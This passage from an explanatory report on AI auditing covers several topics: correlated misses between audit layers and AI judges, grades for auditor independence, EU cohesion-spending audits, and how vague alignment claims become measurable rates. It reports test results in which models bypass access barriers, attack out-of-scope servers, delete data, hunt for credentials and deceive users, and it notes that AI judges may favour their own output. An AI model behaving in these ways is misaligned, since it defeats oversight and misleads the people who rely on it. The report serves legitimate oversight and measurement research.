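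If the external auditor can't recheck the same records, IAASB allows them to examine similar ones, but this is less informative. At least two errors would turn up in a sample of 80 similar records about one time in five, even if internal audit's figure of 1% was right. If the external auditor instead finds two errors in records that internal audit passed, internal audit definitely missed them, provided the external auditor judged those records correctly.

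The external auditor should also recheck the 4 reported errors. If one was a false alarm, the estimate falls to about 3.2%. The auditor should also find out why internal audit missed the other two errors, which it did not report. If both were requests disguised as fiction, internal audit may have missed most such requests, and the external auditor would want to read a separate sample of them.

### Errors that both layers miss

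Re-performance reveals only the errors that the second auditor recognises. A *shared miss* is an error that both layers overlook for the same reason, for instance because they use the same written instructions or the same AI model.

Suppose one layer misses a share *a* of errors and the other misses a share *b*. If their misses are unrelated, they both miss *a* × *b*. If the misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

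*ab* + ρ√(*a*(1 − *a*) · *b*(1 − *b*))

Ghanem and Al-Bander use this relationship to analyse AI auditors, but it holds for any two reviewers. If 5% of records are in error and each layer misses 20% of errors, independent layers leave 4% of the errors, or 0.2% of the records. If the layers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, they leave 12% of the errors, or 0.6% of the records. In a log of 10,000 records, that is 20 remaining errors with independent layers and 60 with correlated ones.

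| Out of 500 errors | Independent layers | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both layers find | 320 | 360 |
| Only internal audit finds | 80 | 40 |
| Only the external auditor finds | 80 | 40 |
| Both layers miss | 20 | 60 |

Internal audit misses 100 errors in either case. The external auditor finds 80 of them if the two layers miss errors independently, but only 40 if their misses are correlated. Internal audit therefore looks more reliable in the correlated case, even though 60 errors remain instead of 20.

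Auditors might try to estimate the remaining errors from the overlap between the two layers' findings, a method ecologists use to count wild animals. Suppose there are 500 errors and each layer finds 400. If 320 of these are the same, the estimated total is 400 × 400 / 320, or 500. The two layers together found 480, so the method correctly estimates that 20 remain. But if 360 are the same, the estimated total is 444. The layers together found 440, so the method estimates that about 4 remain, when 60 do. The method assumes that the layers miss errors independently, so it can't be used to check whether they do. To measure how often both layers miss the same error, the auditor has to see how they judge records it already knows to be errors, such as planted cases.

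Separate teams can miss the same things even if they never work together. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Later theory explained this by the fact that some inputs are hard for everyone. Hiring a second firm removes misses that come from shared tools or instructions, but a cleverly disguised request may deceive both firms.

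### How much nine AI judges add

AI reviewers from different companies are an inexpensive way to add layers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how independent such reviewers are, using nine models from seven model families. On the main dataset, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct.

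The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. Kohli put this into the design-effect formula for clustered records:

effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The 95% interval is 2.07 to 2.31. By this formula, even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes.

All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time. If the judges had been independent, it would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. A majority vote of the panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%. On two other datasets of the same general kind, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. (An auditor can't identify the best judge without a set of known answers.)

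Using different vendors helped very little. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each family, the seven judges were worth 1.93 votes. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation.

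Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes. They were worth 1.99 on a separate test of choosing the better of two AI answers. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, but he simulated the panels by drawing labels from the pool of human answers and treating the people as interchangeable.

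The study did not involve auditing, and newer models may be more or less correlated. The correlation could also differ for rare violations in a log. But the results are a good reason not to treat agreement between several AI reviewers as several independent confirmations.

The correlation between pairs of reviewers doesn't determine how many errors a panel will miss. Ghanem and Al-Bander consider reviewers who each miss 10% of errors, with a correlation of 0.44. If the correlation exists because some errors are invisible to every reviewer, a panel of nine will miss about 4.6% of errors. If errors instead vary gradually in difficulty, the panel will miss only about 0.9%. Data on two reviewers fits both explanations equally well, so an auditor would have to test at least three reviewers on the same known errors to tell which is right.

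### Grading independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that audits of AI agents should report their independence as three grades, each from 0 to 3. The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because an adversary who wants an undeserved good report needs only one weak point.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the audited AI | Who could have altered the evidence |
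|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The auditor reviews its own work | The same model, tools and hosting | The audited agent, which wrote its own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but a different version of the model | The company that keeps the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | At most a cloud provider | Nobody after the records are signed and witnessed, though the provider could fabricate them beforehand |
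| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, with enforceable access | No component that learns from data; some checks use fixed rules | Only someone who compromises the secure hardware that produces the records |

If a company won't disclose which model and tools it uses, the grade for shared components can't be higher than 1. Illinois has the developer hire its own auditor, so an audit there would normally get a 2 for control. A human expert who repeats a check shares no software with the audited AI, but may still struggle with the same records.

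Ghanem and Al-Bander also model an internal audit team that uses a second AI agent from the same model family and reads the provider's logs. In their model, the team finds and reports 5.9% of the faults that the audited agent missed and that the team could in principle see. They derive this figure from three assumptions rather than from measurement: each agent misses 10% of faults, 90% of those misses have a shared cause, and the team reports 60% of what the second agent finds. Under these assumptions, the second agent catches 9.9% of the missed faults, and the team reports 60% of those, or 5.9%.

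With other plausible values for the last two assumptions, the result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. The model also leaves out faults that the human team would find by itself. It gives a detection rate of zero for faults that leave no trace in the logs, such as an operator rewriting the logs, whatever the auditor assumes for the other quantities.

The model can also be used to compare ways of improving an audit. In the model, an external firm that uses the developer's own model family finds and reports 8.9% of missed faults in the worst category. An internal team with a different vendor's model, some fixed-rule checks and tamper-proof records finds and reports 51.6%, or 30.6% under a less generous assumption about those checks. If these assumptions are roughly right, changing the auditor's tools can matter more than changing who employs the auditor. But nobody has yet tested whether the grades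 predict how many faults real audits find. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose testing this by planting known faults in AI agents. They regard the minimum grades they suggest for high-risk systems as placeholders.

### When reliance is worth it

Reliance saves the most work when the tolerable rate is very low. At a tolerable rate of 1%, an external auditor who credits earlier work with halving the risk saves 69 reviews, fewer than the 80 re-performed in the earlier example. At 0.1%, the same credit saves 693 reviews, and crediting the earlier work with quartering the risk saves 1,386.

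An auditor may also lack the skills to do the work itself. Desai argues that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals know how to examine governance, controls and evidence. Neither background qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. An accounting firm that judged biological experiments itself might make more mistakes than the specialists it was checking.

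Access is another reason to rely on internal auditors' work. Gomez and colleagues explain that internal auditors are supposed to have unrestricted access to company information, whereas a developer may not want an outside firm to see its code or its customers' conversations. The external auditor still has to repeat some of the checks, perhaps on the developer's premises. If the developer doesn't allow that, the external auditor can't tell whether the internal auditors' results are right.

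Earlier work also goes out of date. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at about 110 days. They expect tests of a model's behaviour to lose value fastest, because attackers keep finding new methods. Checks on logging and access controls last longer, and checks on governance last longest. A six-month-old test of a classifier may therefore deserve no credit, even if the evaluator did it well.

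Several good evaluations can still leave gaps. One firm may test the model and another the classifier, while nobody tests what happens when an agent uses both with a customer's software. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents and found 58 on audits of how the parts of AI systems work together. Nearly two-thirds of these proposed an audit method without applying an existing one. Aerospace auditors, by contrast, need tests of the whole system to establish that it has no system-level faults. An AI auditor who adds up the results for separate components would miss errors that arise only when the components interact.

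An auditor most needs to rely on others for specialist tests of severe dangers, which are also the tests it is least able to repeat. It can hire its own expert to repeat some of them, preferably one with no ties to the developer or the original evaluator. When ECA auditors can't reach the confidence they need, they must get more evidence from other sources or limit the scope of their conclusion. An AI auditor that can't check the evidence on biological weapons could follow the same rule and exclude that subject from its opinion.

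## How layered auditing has worked in European Union spending

Several layers of auditors estimate the error in overlapping sets of European Union payments and publish their results, so outsiders can see how far the estimates differ. The fullest record comes from cohesion policy, which pays for projects such as transport links and job training, mainly in poorer regions. Its budget for 2014–2020 was €404.8 billion, according to a European Court of Auditors (ECA) press release on Presseportal.

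### The chain of checks

When a city claims EU money for a new tram line, a *managing authority*, usually a ministry or regional office, checks and pays the claim. A separate national *audit authority* later draws a sample of projects and looks for payments that broke the rules. The Commission then checks the audit authority's work. Euronews (2024) describes these as the three levels of control. The European Court of Auditors (ECA) is separate from them and draws its own sample.

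Each year the audit authority sends the Commission the projected error rate before corrections (the *total error rate*) and the residual rate. Both arrive in an *assurance package* with the accounts and the auditor's opinion. The Commission reviews the packages, visits some of the countries and recalculates the rates it doubts.

National samples can be small. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/67* (2023), which sets out ready-made sampling methods for the 2021–2027 funds, requires a statistical sample of at least 30 units. If a programme's controls fall into the better categories, the auditor may limit the sample to 50 units. For populations under 300 units, the auditor may instead pick at least 10% of the units at random without calculating how precise the result is.

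The Commission expects a confidence level of at least 60% where controls are highly reliable, and at least 90% where they are not. If a sample of 50 units contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 1.8% at 60% confidence, but 5.8% at 95%. These limits come from the formula for a clean sample, which counts units, so they are only a rough guide for money. A national auditor who reports a rate below 2% from such a sample is therefore relying heavily on the judgement that the controls are good.

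### The 2% threshold

The ECA treats error above 2% of spending as *material*, meaning large enough to affect its opinion. The error rate covers money spent in breach of EU or national rules. It does not measure fraud or waste. In one year's audit, the ECA also found 19 cases of suspected fraud, according to Presseportal.

Each layer responds differently when the residual error rate is above 2%. National authorities normally make further corrections until the rate is back down to 2%. A Commission department can enter a *reservation* in its annual report, formally warning that it can't vouch for part of the spending. In the 2007–2013 period, a programme with an error rate above 5% got a reservation unless the authorities had already made the corrections and carried out an action plan. Between 2% and 5%, the decision depended mainly on how much error remained after several years of corrections.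 The Commission can also interrupt payments.

The ECA can't withhold money, but it can issue a *qualified* opinion if the problems are limited or an *adverse* one if they are widespread. Its opinion on EU spending in 2025 was adverse for the seventh year in a row, according to The Brussels Times' *The devil in the details*.

Because authorities can stop correcting errors once they reach 2%, the threshold also works as a target. In a review of cohesion spending in 2014–2020, the European Court of Auditors (2024) noted that a package reporting exactly 2% has no safety margin. If an upper layer finds further errors worth 0.3% of the spending, the rate rises to 2.3% and the package fails. Around half of the packages the Court audited were above 2% once it added the errors it had found. An AI developer that corrected errors only until its best estimate reached the tolerable rate would have no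 safety margin either.

### Single audit

Under the *single audit* principle, each layer builds on the work of the layer below instead of repeating it. This saves auditors' time and means the city with the tram line doesn't have to show the same invoices to three sets of officials.

The principle's current legal form is Article 80 of Regulation 2021/1060, which limits how often the audit authority and the Commission may audit the same project. A small project normally gets one audit before it is complete, and a larger one at most one a year. If the Commission considers a national auditor's opinions reliable, it may audit only that auditor's work. These limits don't apply where there are signs of fraud, or where the Commission needs to repeat some checks to find out whether the national auditor is doing its job.

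The limits complicate random sampling because the auditor may draw a project that nobody is allowed to audit again. Under the Delegated Regulation, the auditor can remove such projects before drawing the sample or replace them afterwards. The auditor still calculates the error rate for the full population, and so has to assume that the protected projects contain as much error as the others.

In exceptional cases, the auditor may do the same when a project's supporting documents are unavailable. The Irish auditing standard would count that project as an error. Two audit layers that treat missing documents differently can therefore get different error rates from the same files. Eunews' *MFF 2028–2034* (2026) reports that missing documents made up 19% of the error the ECA estimated in EU spending for 2025.

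### The 2013 dispute

In 2013, the ECA published a special report on how single audit was working in cohesion spending. Under Article 73 of the rules then in force, the Commission could formally rely on a national auditor's opinion about a programme and send its own auditors elsewhere. The ECA questioned whether some programmes had met the conditions for this status when they received it.

The European Commission's *Replies of the Commission to the Special Report* (2013) contains much of the evidence. Even with legal powers and years of access, the Commission did not formally rely on lower-layer auditors until 2012, the sixth year of a seven-year budget, because it first had to repeat enough of each auditor's checks. By the end of 2013, it considered that 61 of 434 programmes met the conditions for this reliance.

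The Commission had sent out 269 audit missions since 2009. Its regional policy department concluded that 38 of the 47 audit authorities it examined were reliable, and its employment department concluded that 78 of 84 were. During these missions the Commission shared its audit checklists with national auditors. That probably helped the weaker ones, but if a checklist omitted an item, the Commission and the national auditors could both miss the same error.

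The Commission also reviewed the error rates that the national auditors reported. In 2013, it adjusted the rates for 21% of regional programmes and 15% of employment programmes. It considered another 11% of the rates unreliable and replaced them with *flat rates*, standard figures of 5%, 10%, 25% or 100%. It had intervened more often for spending declared in 2009, for which its regional department raised the reported rate or substituted a flat rate in more than half of cases.

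The ECA found that five audit authorities had understated error rates for regional programmes in 2010, 2011 or 2012. The Commission replied that it had already distrusted three of them, used flat rates and interrupted payments. It said that the national auditor's opinion was already qualified in the fourth case and that the residual risk was below 2% in the fifth. The Commission also noted that the ECA had agreed with its assessment in 133 of the 138 cases reviewed.

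One disagreement concerned two programmes whose auditor had excluded some beneficiaries' spending from the sampling population because earlier audits had found no errors in it. The Commission accepted that this broke the rules, but said it had no effect on the error rates and noted that the new method raised audit coverage from 5% to 20%. Higher coverage doesn't establish whether the excluded beneficiaries were still free of errors that year.

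The Commission's best evidence was a comparison of its final estimates with the ECA's. For employment spending in 2011, the Commission's range was 2.0% to 2.5% and the ECA's estimate was 2.2%. In 2012 the range was 2.3% to 3.2% and the ECA's estimate was at the top of it, 3.2%. So the chain could produce figures close to an independent estimate, at least when the Commission had repeated many checks and replaced the rates it didn't trust.

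### The later gap

Since 2017, the European Court of Auditors (ECA) has measured the errors that remain after national authorities and the Commission have made their corrections. The Brussels Times' *EU auditors and the European Commission at odds about error rate* reports that the ECA says it had relied too much on single audit until then. The change made the ECA's estimate more comparable with the Commission's residual rate, but the two have not converged.

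For the 2020–2021 accounts, the Commission estimated a residual rate of 1.9%, with a maximum of 2.7% if errors still under investigation were confirmed. The ECA considers the maximum closer to the true rate. Its own estimate for cohesion spending in the 2014–2020 period was 4.8%, down from 6% in the previous period. The 1.9% and 4.8% estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold, though they aren't strictly comparable because the Commission's covers a single accounting year.

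The ECA's more recent annual estimates are higher still.

| Year | ECA estimate for cohesion | ECA estimate for all EU spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 9.3% | 5.6% |
| 2024 | 5.7% | 3.6% |
| 2025 | 6.6% | 3.8% |

The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from the European Court of Auditors, and The Brussels Times reports those for 2025. Each is an estimate from a sample, so some of the year-to-year change may be due to chance. But all three cohesion figures are well above 2%.

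Weak checks at the lowest level explain some of the gap. Euronews reports that the ECA found 171 additional errors after all three levels had finished. Economic.bg's *EU Cohesion Policy* lists three main causes of error: poor administration by national authorities, negligence or suspected intent, and problems with the rules beneficiaries must follow. Better sampling by the upper levels wouldn't remove these causes, but it would measure their effects more accurately.

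The Commission's review of the national reports does not make up for what the lower layers miss. In 2021, the ECA concluded that the Commission's published error rates were a minimum and not final. According to European Sources Online, it reached this conclusion because the Commission's own audits covered few programmes and projects, its desk reviews had inherent limits, and there were problems with its audit work. In a desk review, an official works from the auditor's report and may ask for more detail. This can expose a faulty projection or a missing part of the population, but it is unlikely to reveal that the auditor overlooked an ineligible invoice. Similarly, an AI auditor who only reads a safety evaluator's report is unlikely to find problems that the evaluator overlooked.

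The Commission rejected the main criticism. It called its method "appropriate" given its objectives, its resources and the number of files, and refused to propose a change in the law, according to Agence Europe's *European Court of Auditors believes that level of error in cohesion policy*. It partly accepted a recommendation to improve its audit work. With 434 programmes, the Commission could not have repeated every national audit each year, so its argument about resources has some force. But limited resources justify widening the margin of uncertainty around the estimate rather than lowering the estimate itself.

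The comparison also depends on how errors are valued. Eligibility problems, such as costs the rules don't cover, made up 51% of the error in 2025, according to Eunews, and breaches of procurement rules 26%. If the city awards the tram contract without the required competition, it still gets a tram line, so someone has to decide how much of the price counts as error. In 2025, the European Court of Auditors changed how it quantifies procurement errors, which slightly lowered its estimate even though the payments and breaches were the same under either method.

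### Corrections that arrive late

A residual rate is only as accurate as the record of corrections used to calculate it. The European Court of Auditors (2025) found that the total amount of these corrections is not public and that the amounts the Commission does report are not reliable enough. Member states did not always accurately report the corrections made after their own auditors' checks. If a country overstates its corrections by 1% of its spending, a true residual rate of 2.5% looks like 1.5%, even if the auditor drew and assessed the sample without error.

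Corrections can also take years. According to Presseportal, the Commission did not adopt its first decision to impose a financial correction for the 2014–2020 period until September 2025. National authorities, which have the main responsibility for recovering the money, had already made corrections of their own, but the strongest penalty in the system had little effect while the programmes were running.

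In earlier years, some programmes recorded more corrections than estimated errors, which gave them a negative residual rate. From its 2011 reports onwards, the Commission set negative rates to zero so that surplus corrections in one programme could not offset errors in another. An auditor who combines results from several of an AI developer's products would need the same rule.

### Residual error studies in external aid

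The Commission also runs residual error studies of its aid to countries outside the EU. A contractor samples closed contracts, after all the planned checks and recoveries, and estimates how much of the money is still in error. If an earlier auditor has checked a transaction, the contractor can rely on that work instead of examining the transaction again. The ECA has objected in several annual reports that this reliance and other features of the method may make the estimate too low, but the Commission has defended the method.

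Relying on earlier auditors' checks can lower the estimated error rate. Suppose the contractor samples 200 payments of equal size and accepts 80 as correct because earlier auditors checked them. It examines the other 120 and finds that 3 are wrong, a rate of 2.5%. Dividing 3 by all 200 gives 1.5%, which is below the threshold. If the 80 accepted payments were wrong just as often, they would contain 2 more errors, and the true rate in the sample would be 2.5%.

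The earlier audits may well have removed some errors. If they removed half, one would remain among the 80, and the rate would be 2%. The contractor can't estimate how many remain without examining some of the 80 itself. The study is meant to find errors that earlier checks missed, so accepting those checks as correct assumes part of the answer. The contractor could at least report separate results for the payments it examined and those it accepted.

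The ECA has found similar reliance in aid that the Commission pays through partner organisations, such as United Nations agencies and national development banks. These partners handled €16.5 billion between 2021 and 2025. Income Magazine's *Curtea de Conturi Europeană* reports the ECA's finding that the Commission relies largely on information from the partners and makes few on-the-spot checks. The Commission assesses a partner's systems and controls before relying on them, but doesn't regularly review whether the assessment still holds. An AI auditor would take the same risk by accrediting an evaluator once and never reassessing it.

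### How payments differ from AI records

An EU payment leaves contracts, invoices and often a physical result, so the ECA can examine the same evidence after every other layer has finished. If an AI developer deletes its users' conversations after a month, a later auditor can read the earlier reviewer's verdicts but can't check them.

A payment also has an amount, so an auditor can say how much of it is wrong. If a €100,000 grant includes €3,000 of ineligible travel, the error is 3% of the grant. An exchange in which a model explained half of a cyberattack has no such figure. The auditor could count it as a whole error or give it a severity score, but the score would be a judgement. EU auditors face the same difficulty with procurement errors, even though they know the price of the contract.

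Finally, EU payments have to follow legal rules that predate the spending, and a beneficiary who disagrees with an auditor can go to court. For many AI records, the only rule is one that the developer or the auditor wrote. Two audit layers may then report different error rates because they applied different rules, even if neither missed an error. An upper-layer auditor can treat the difference as evidence of missed errors only if both layers applied the same written rule.

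## Turning a vague safety claim into a rate

Developers often describe a model's safety in terms that nobody could apply to a single record. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it called the model "better aligned" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. (*Alignment* means roughly that a model does what its developer and users want, within the limits they set.) An auditor checking this by sampling would first have to decide which records to draw and which of them to count as errors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 uses a similarly vague phrase, "very low alignment risk", about another of the company's models.

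OpenAI's claim appears in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is a developer's report on its safety tests of a model. This one includes many tests, which define misbehaviour differently. In one, the model runs into a barrier such as an "access denied" message and should respect it. Sol looked for a way round in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In another, the model works on a very hard hacking exercise and could cheat by attacking a server outside the task. Sol did so in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. Astra did better on both tests, but its error rate is 19% or zero depending on which behaviour counts as an error. An auditor needs that definition before estimating a rate.

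### The four elements of a measurement

Social scientists have long had this difficulty with abstract ideas such as democracy. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluating AI systems is the same kind of problem, because the concepts are abstract and people often disagree about them. In *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024) offer a template for stating what an evaluation measures: the *amount* of a *concept* in *instances* from a *population*.

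Their example is a search chatbot whose makers know it sometimes produces stereotypes and want to know how often. The amount is the share of responses, the concept is stereotyping, the instances are single responses, and the population is what the chatbot produces in typical use. In audit sampling, an instance is called a unit, and the amount is the quantity to be estimated.

Each element starts as a loose idea and must become a precise definition, then a procedure, before anyone can apply it to records. For the concept, these steps come from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. Auditors might write a definition of "stereotyping", turn it into instructions for reviewers, and have the reviewers label responses. Each step can introduce errors, such as instructions that leave out part of the definition. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the other three elements need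 the same care. For example, a reviewer who sees a response without the user's question may label it differently from one who sees both.

The template shows an auditor which choices to write down. Together with the test set-up, the reviewer and the standard of proof, these choices form the *measurement specification*. The template's designers acknowledge that it doesn't help decide what is worth measuring or what to do about the result.

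### Two rewrites of one claim

OpenAI's largest test of Astra can supply two different rates. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. For each task, it kept the conversation up to the last turn and had both models write a new ending, while another AI model simulated the responses of any tools they used. An automated monitor then graded each ending from 0 to 4 for misaligned behaviour.

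| Element | Serious overreach | Any misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | An action that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking (grades 3 and 4) | The same, plus milder faults such as overstating confidence in a result (grades 1 to 4) |
| Unit | The last turn of a coding task | The last turn of a coding task |
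| Population | Past internal tasks that used a tool and that OpenAI could reconstruct | The same tasks |
| Quantity | Share of last turns flagged | Share of last turns flagged |
| Rate for Astra | 0.063% | About 13.7% |
| Rate for Sol | 0.135% | About 19.6% |

An auditor could reasonably choose the narrow definition if worried about damage to systems, or the broad one if worried about whether staff can believe the model's reports. Astra's rate is about 220 times higher under the broad definition, with the same records and monitor. Sampling error is trivial by comparison. If the tasks were a random sample, the upper limit for serious overreach would be about 0.08%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short summary of the card, mentions "roughly half as many flags" for serious behaviour but gives neither rate.

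OpenAI's claim was a comparison of the two models, which holds up better across definitions of misalignment than either model's rate does. Astra had 53% fewer flags than Sol under the narrow definition and about 30% fewer under the broad one. But OpenAI also reports that the monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys, so an auditor who defined misalignment as that behavior alone would have rated Sol better.

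Comparing rates from different system cards is riskier. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reports a rate of 0.01% for grade 3 behaviour in a similar test. Astra's rate of 0.063% is about six times higher, but that doesn't mean Astra is six times worse. The tasks came from different traffic, and by September OpenAI had increased the number of kinds of misalignment it tracks from 6 to 11, which can raise the rate even if the models behave identically.

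Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, they argue that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on comparing attack success rates that measure different things.

### The ASSERT study

In *ASSERT*, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) measured how much a rate changes when they change only the specification and keep the same audited model. ASSERT is also the name of their software for running an audit from a written specification. In their main case study, they tested how often GPT-5.5 deceives the people it talks to.

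They first defined deception as *material misrepresentation*. This occurs when the model conveys something that conflicts with the facts supplied for the test, or claims more certainty than those facts support, and correcting it could change what the user believes or decides. Clearly marked fiction doesn't count, and a later correction doesn't cancel an earlier misrepresentation. They rejected a definition based on intent because a reviewer can't establish intent from a transcript. They also rejected counting only plainly false statements because that would have missed misleading omissions and invented sources.

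Fogliato and colleagues turned this definition into ten criteria. Six describe behaviour that should never appear, such as claiming to have run code when the model hasn't. The other four describe behaviour that should appear when the situation calls for it, such as admitting uncertainty. A conversation complies only if it meets every criterion that applies to it.

The researchers combined the six forbidden behaviours with four situations, in which the user relies on the answer, starts from a false premise, challenges a contradiction or asks for an official statement. They used five scenarios for each of the 24 combinations, which made 120 conversations. Grok-4.3, an xAI model, wrote the scenarios and played the user for six turns. GPT-5.5 also acted as the judge, and labelled 82% of the conversations compliant. The researchers then changed one design choice at a time.

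| What changed | Share of conversations labelled compliant |
|---|---|
| Nothing; the same judge read the same conversations five more times | 81–83% |
| Nothing; the models held new conversations from the same scenarios, three times | 82–87% |
| The situation, with each of the four reported separately | 77–87% |
| The model playing the user (GPT-5.5 instead of Grok-4.3) | Above 90% |
| The judge, on the same conversations | 80–95% |
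| The standard of proof, on the same conversations | About 80% to above 90% |

The first two rows show how much the rate varies by itself, and Fogliato and colleagues treat any change smaller than the 82–87% spread as noise. For the last row, they told the judge to flag a forbidden behaviour either on any plausible evidence or only when the evidence was direct and unambiguous. They kept each behaviour's definition the same, so two auditors who define deception identically could still report rates more than 10 points apart.

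Changing the judge had a larger effect. GPT-5.5 gave 82%, Anthropic's Opus-4.7 gave 80% and Grok-4.3 gave 95%. All three read the same conversations, so chance in sampling them can't explain the difference. GPT-5.5 and Opus-4.7 gave similar rates but often disagreed about individual cases. Both flagged only 10 of the 36 conversations that at least one of them flagged. Opus-4.7 more often flagged cases where the model partly yielded to an insistent user, while GPT-5.5 more often flagged literal factual errors.

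Fogliato and colleagues also had each judge make one overall decision per conversation, without the ten criteria. GPT-5.5 and Opus-4.7 both gave 84% but disagreed on 20 conversations, and Grok-4.3 gave 99%. The usual corrections for a reviewer's mistakes don't resolve such disagreements, because they need reference records whose labels everyone accepts as correct.

The number of criteria can also change the rate. Suppose a model behaves perfectly, but the judge wrongly marks each criterion as violated 2% of the time, independently of the others. With five criteria, about 90% of conversations would pass. If the auditor split those five into ten narrower criteria, only about 82% would pass. Fogliato and colleagues give the general formula but warn that a real judge's errors may not be independent.

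Rates for concepts other than deception can also be fragile. Similar tests covered three others: how a model represents disabled people, how it responds to a person in crisis, and whether it infers sensitive facts about users. In the crisis tests, the rate for the worst-case way of prompting the model differed by more than 30 points from the rate for a natural mixture of prompts. For sensitive inferences, no single change moved the overall rate by more than about 6 points. An auditor therefore can't tell whether a rate is fragile or stable without trying some alternatives.

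### Rankings that change with the judge

Buyers and regulators may care more about which system is safer than about a rate. Fogliato and colleagues ran the same 120 scenarios on three models and had each model judge all the resulting conversations. The table gives the percentage that each judge labelled compliant.

| Judge | GPT-5.5 audited | Opus-4.7 audited | Grok-4.3 audited |
|---|---|---|---|
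| GPT-5.5 | 82 | 64 | 50 |
| Opus-4.7 | 80 | 97 | 67 |
| Grok-4.3 | 95 | 99 | 97 |

GPT-5.5 and Opus-4.7 each rank first when they are the judge. When Grok-4.3 is the judge, all three models score so high that the order means little. Opus-4.7 flagged only 4 of its own 120 conversations, while GPT-5.5 flagged 43 of the same 120.

Other researchers have found that AI judges tend to favour their own output, and that may have happened here. The table can't confirm it, because a judge might instead give the most weight to the faults that its own training removed. Either way, an auditor comparing two developers should avoid a judge that either of them built. Opus-4.7 is then the only judge left for comparing GPT-5.5 with Grok-4.3, and it puts GPT-5.5 ahead by 13 points. The only judge left for GPT-5.5 and Opus-4.7 is Grok-4.3, which flagged so few conversations that it hardly separates them.

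A developer might want to know its model's particular weakness instead of its rank, but the weakness identified also depended mostly on the judge. All three models did worst on false assertions when GPT-5.5 was the judge, and on holding their position under pressure when Grok-4.3 was. A developer that acted on only one judge's results might fix the wrong weakness.

### Why a larger sample doesn't settle the definition

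With 120 conversations and a rate of 82%, the 90% sampling interval runs from about 76% to 87%. Each end of a 90% interval is also a one-sided 95% limit, so the upper limit on the error rate is about 24%. An auditor can narrow this interval by running more conversations. The table illustrates this with GPT-5.5 as the audited model, assuming that each judge's rate stays the same in larger samples and that the conversations are independent.

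| Conversations | Opus-4.7 as judge | GPT-5.5 as judge | Grok-4.3 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 73–85% | 76–87% | 91–97% |
| 1,200 | 78.0–81.8% | 80.1–83.8% | 93.9–95.9% |
| 12,000 | 79.4–80.6% | 81.4–82.6% | 94.7–95.3% |

With 12,000 conversations, the auditor would have three precise rates whose intervals don't overlap, each an accurate answer to a slightly different question. The spread between the rates from reasonable specifications is *specification uncertainty*, and reading more records doesn't reduce it. An auditor who reported only the last interval in the middle column would seem to know the compliance rate to within about half a percentage point, even though a different judge would have changed it by 13 points.

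Even the sampling intervals may be too narrow. Fogliato and colleagues note that one AI model wrote all the scenarios, and those for the same combination of behaviour and situation may be similar. As with exchanges from a single user, 120 similar conversations provide less information than 120 independent ones.

### Fixing the specification and reporting the range

The first remedy is to write the specification before drawing the sample. Otherwise, a developer or auditor who sees a rate of 82% can find reasons, perhaps sincerely, to prefer a stricter standard of proof and report a rate above 90%. The specification should identify the judge by model and version and include its exact instructions, since either can change the result.

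An auditor can also choose several reasonable specifications in advance, run all of them and publish the range of results beside the sampling interval. For GPT-5.5, the auditor might report that 82% of test conversations complied, with a 90% sampling interval of 76–87%, and that the rate ranged from 80% to 95% across three judges and from about 80% to over 90% across different standards of proof. Changing the judge or the standard of proof takes little extra work because the auditor can reuse the same conversations, whereas changing the simulated user requires generating new ones.

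The range matters most when the auditor compares the result with a tolerable rate. If the auditor would accept deception in up to 15% of these test conversations, GPT-5.5 would pass with Grok-4.3 as judge, since the upper limit is about 10%. It would fail with either of the other judges, since their best estimates, 18% and 20%, are already above 15%. If the tolerable rate were 30%, it would pass with all three, and the auditor wouldn't need to decide which judge was right.

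A cautious auditor could require a system to pass under every specification on the list. Each added specification is another chance to fail, so the auditor has to finalise the list before seeing any results. The opposite rule, which requires a system to pass under only one specification, would be worthless with a long enough list.

The auditor should also choose the metrics and criteria. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors be able to define these instead of validating a company's preselected approach. In the Codex example, a developer free to choose could report the 0.063% and leave out the 13.7%, and an auditor who only checked the arithmetic would confirm the reported figure. The developer should still have input, because it knows its systems best and may notice that a criterion misdescribes how a tool works. Brundage and colleagues would give companies structured opportunities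 to correct factual errors, but no undue influence on the conclusions.

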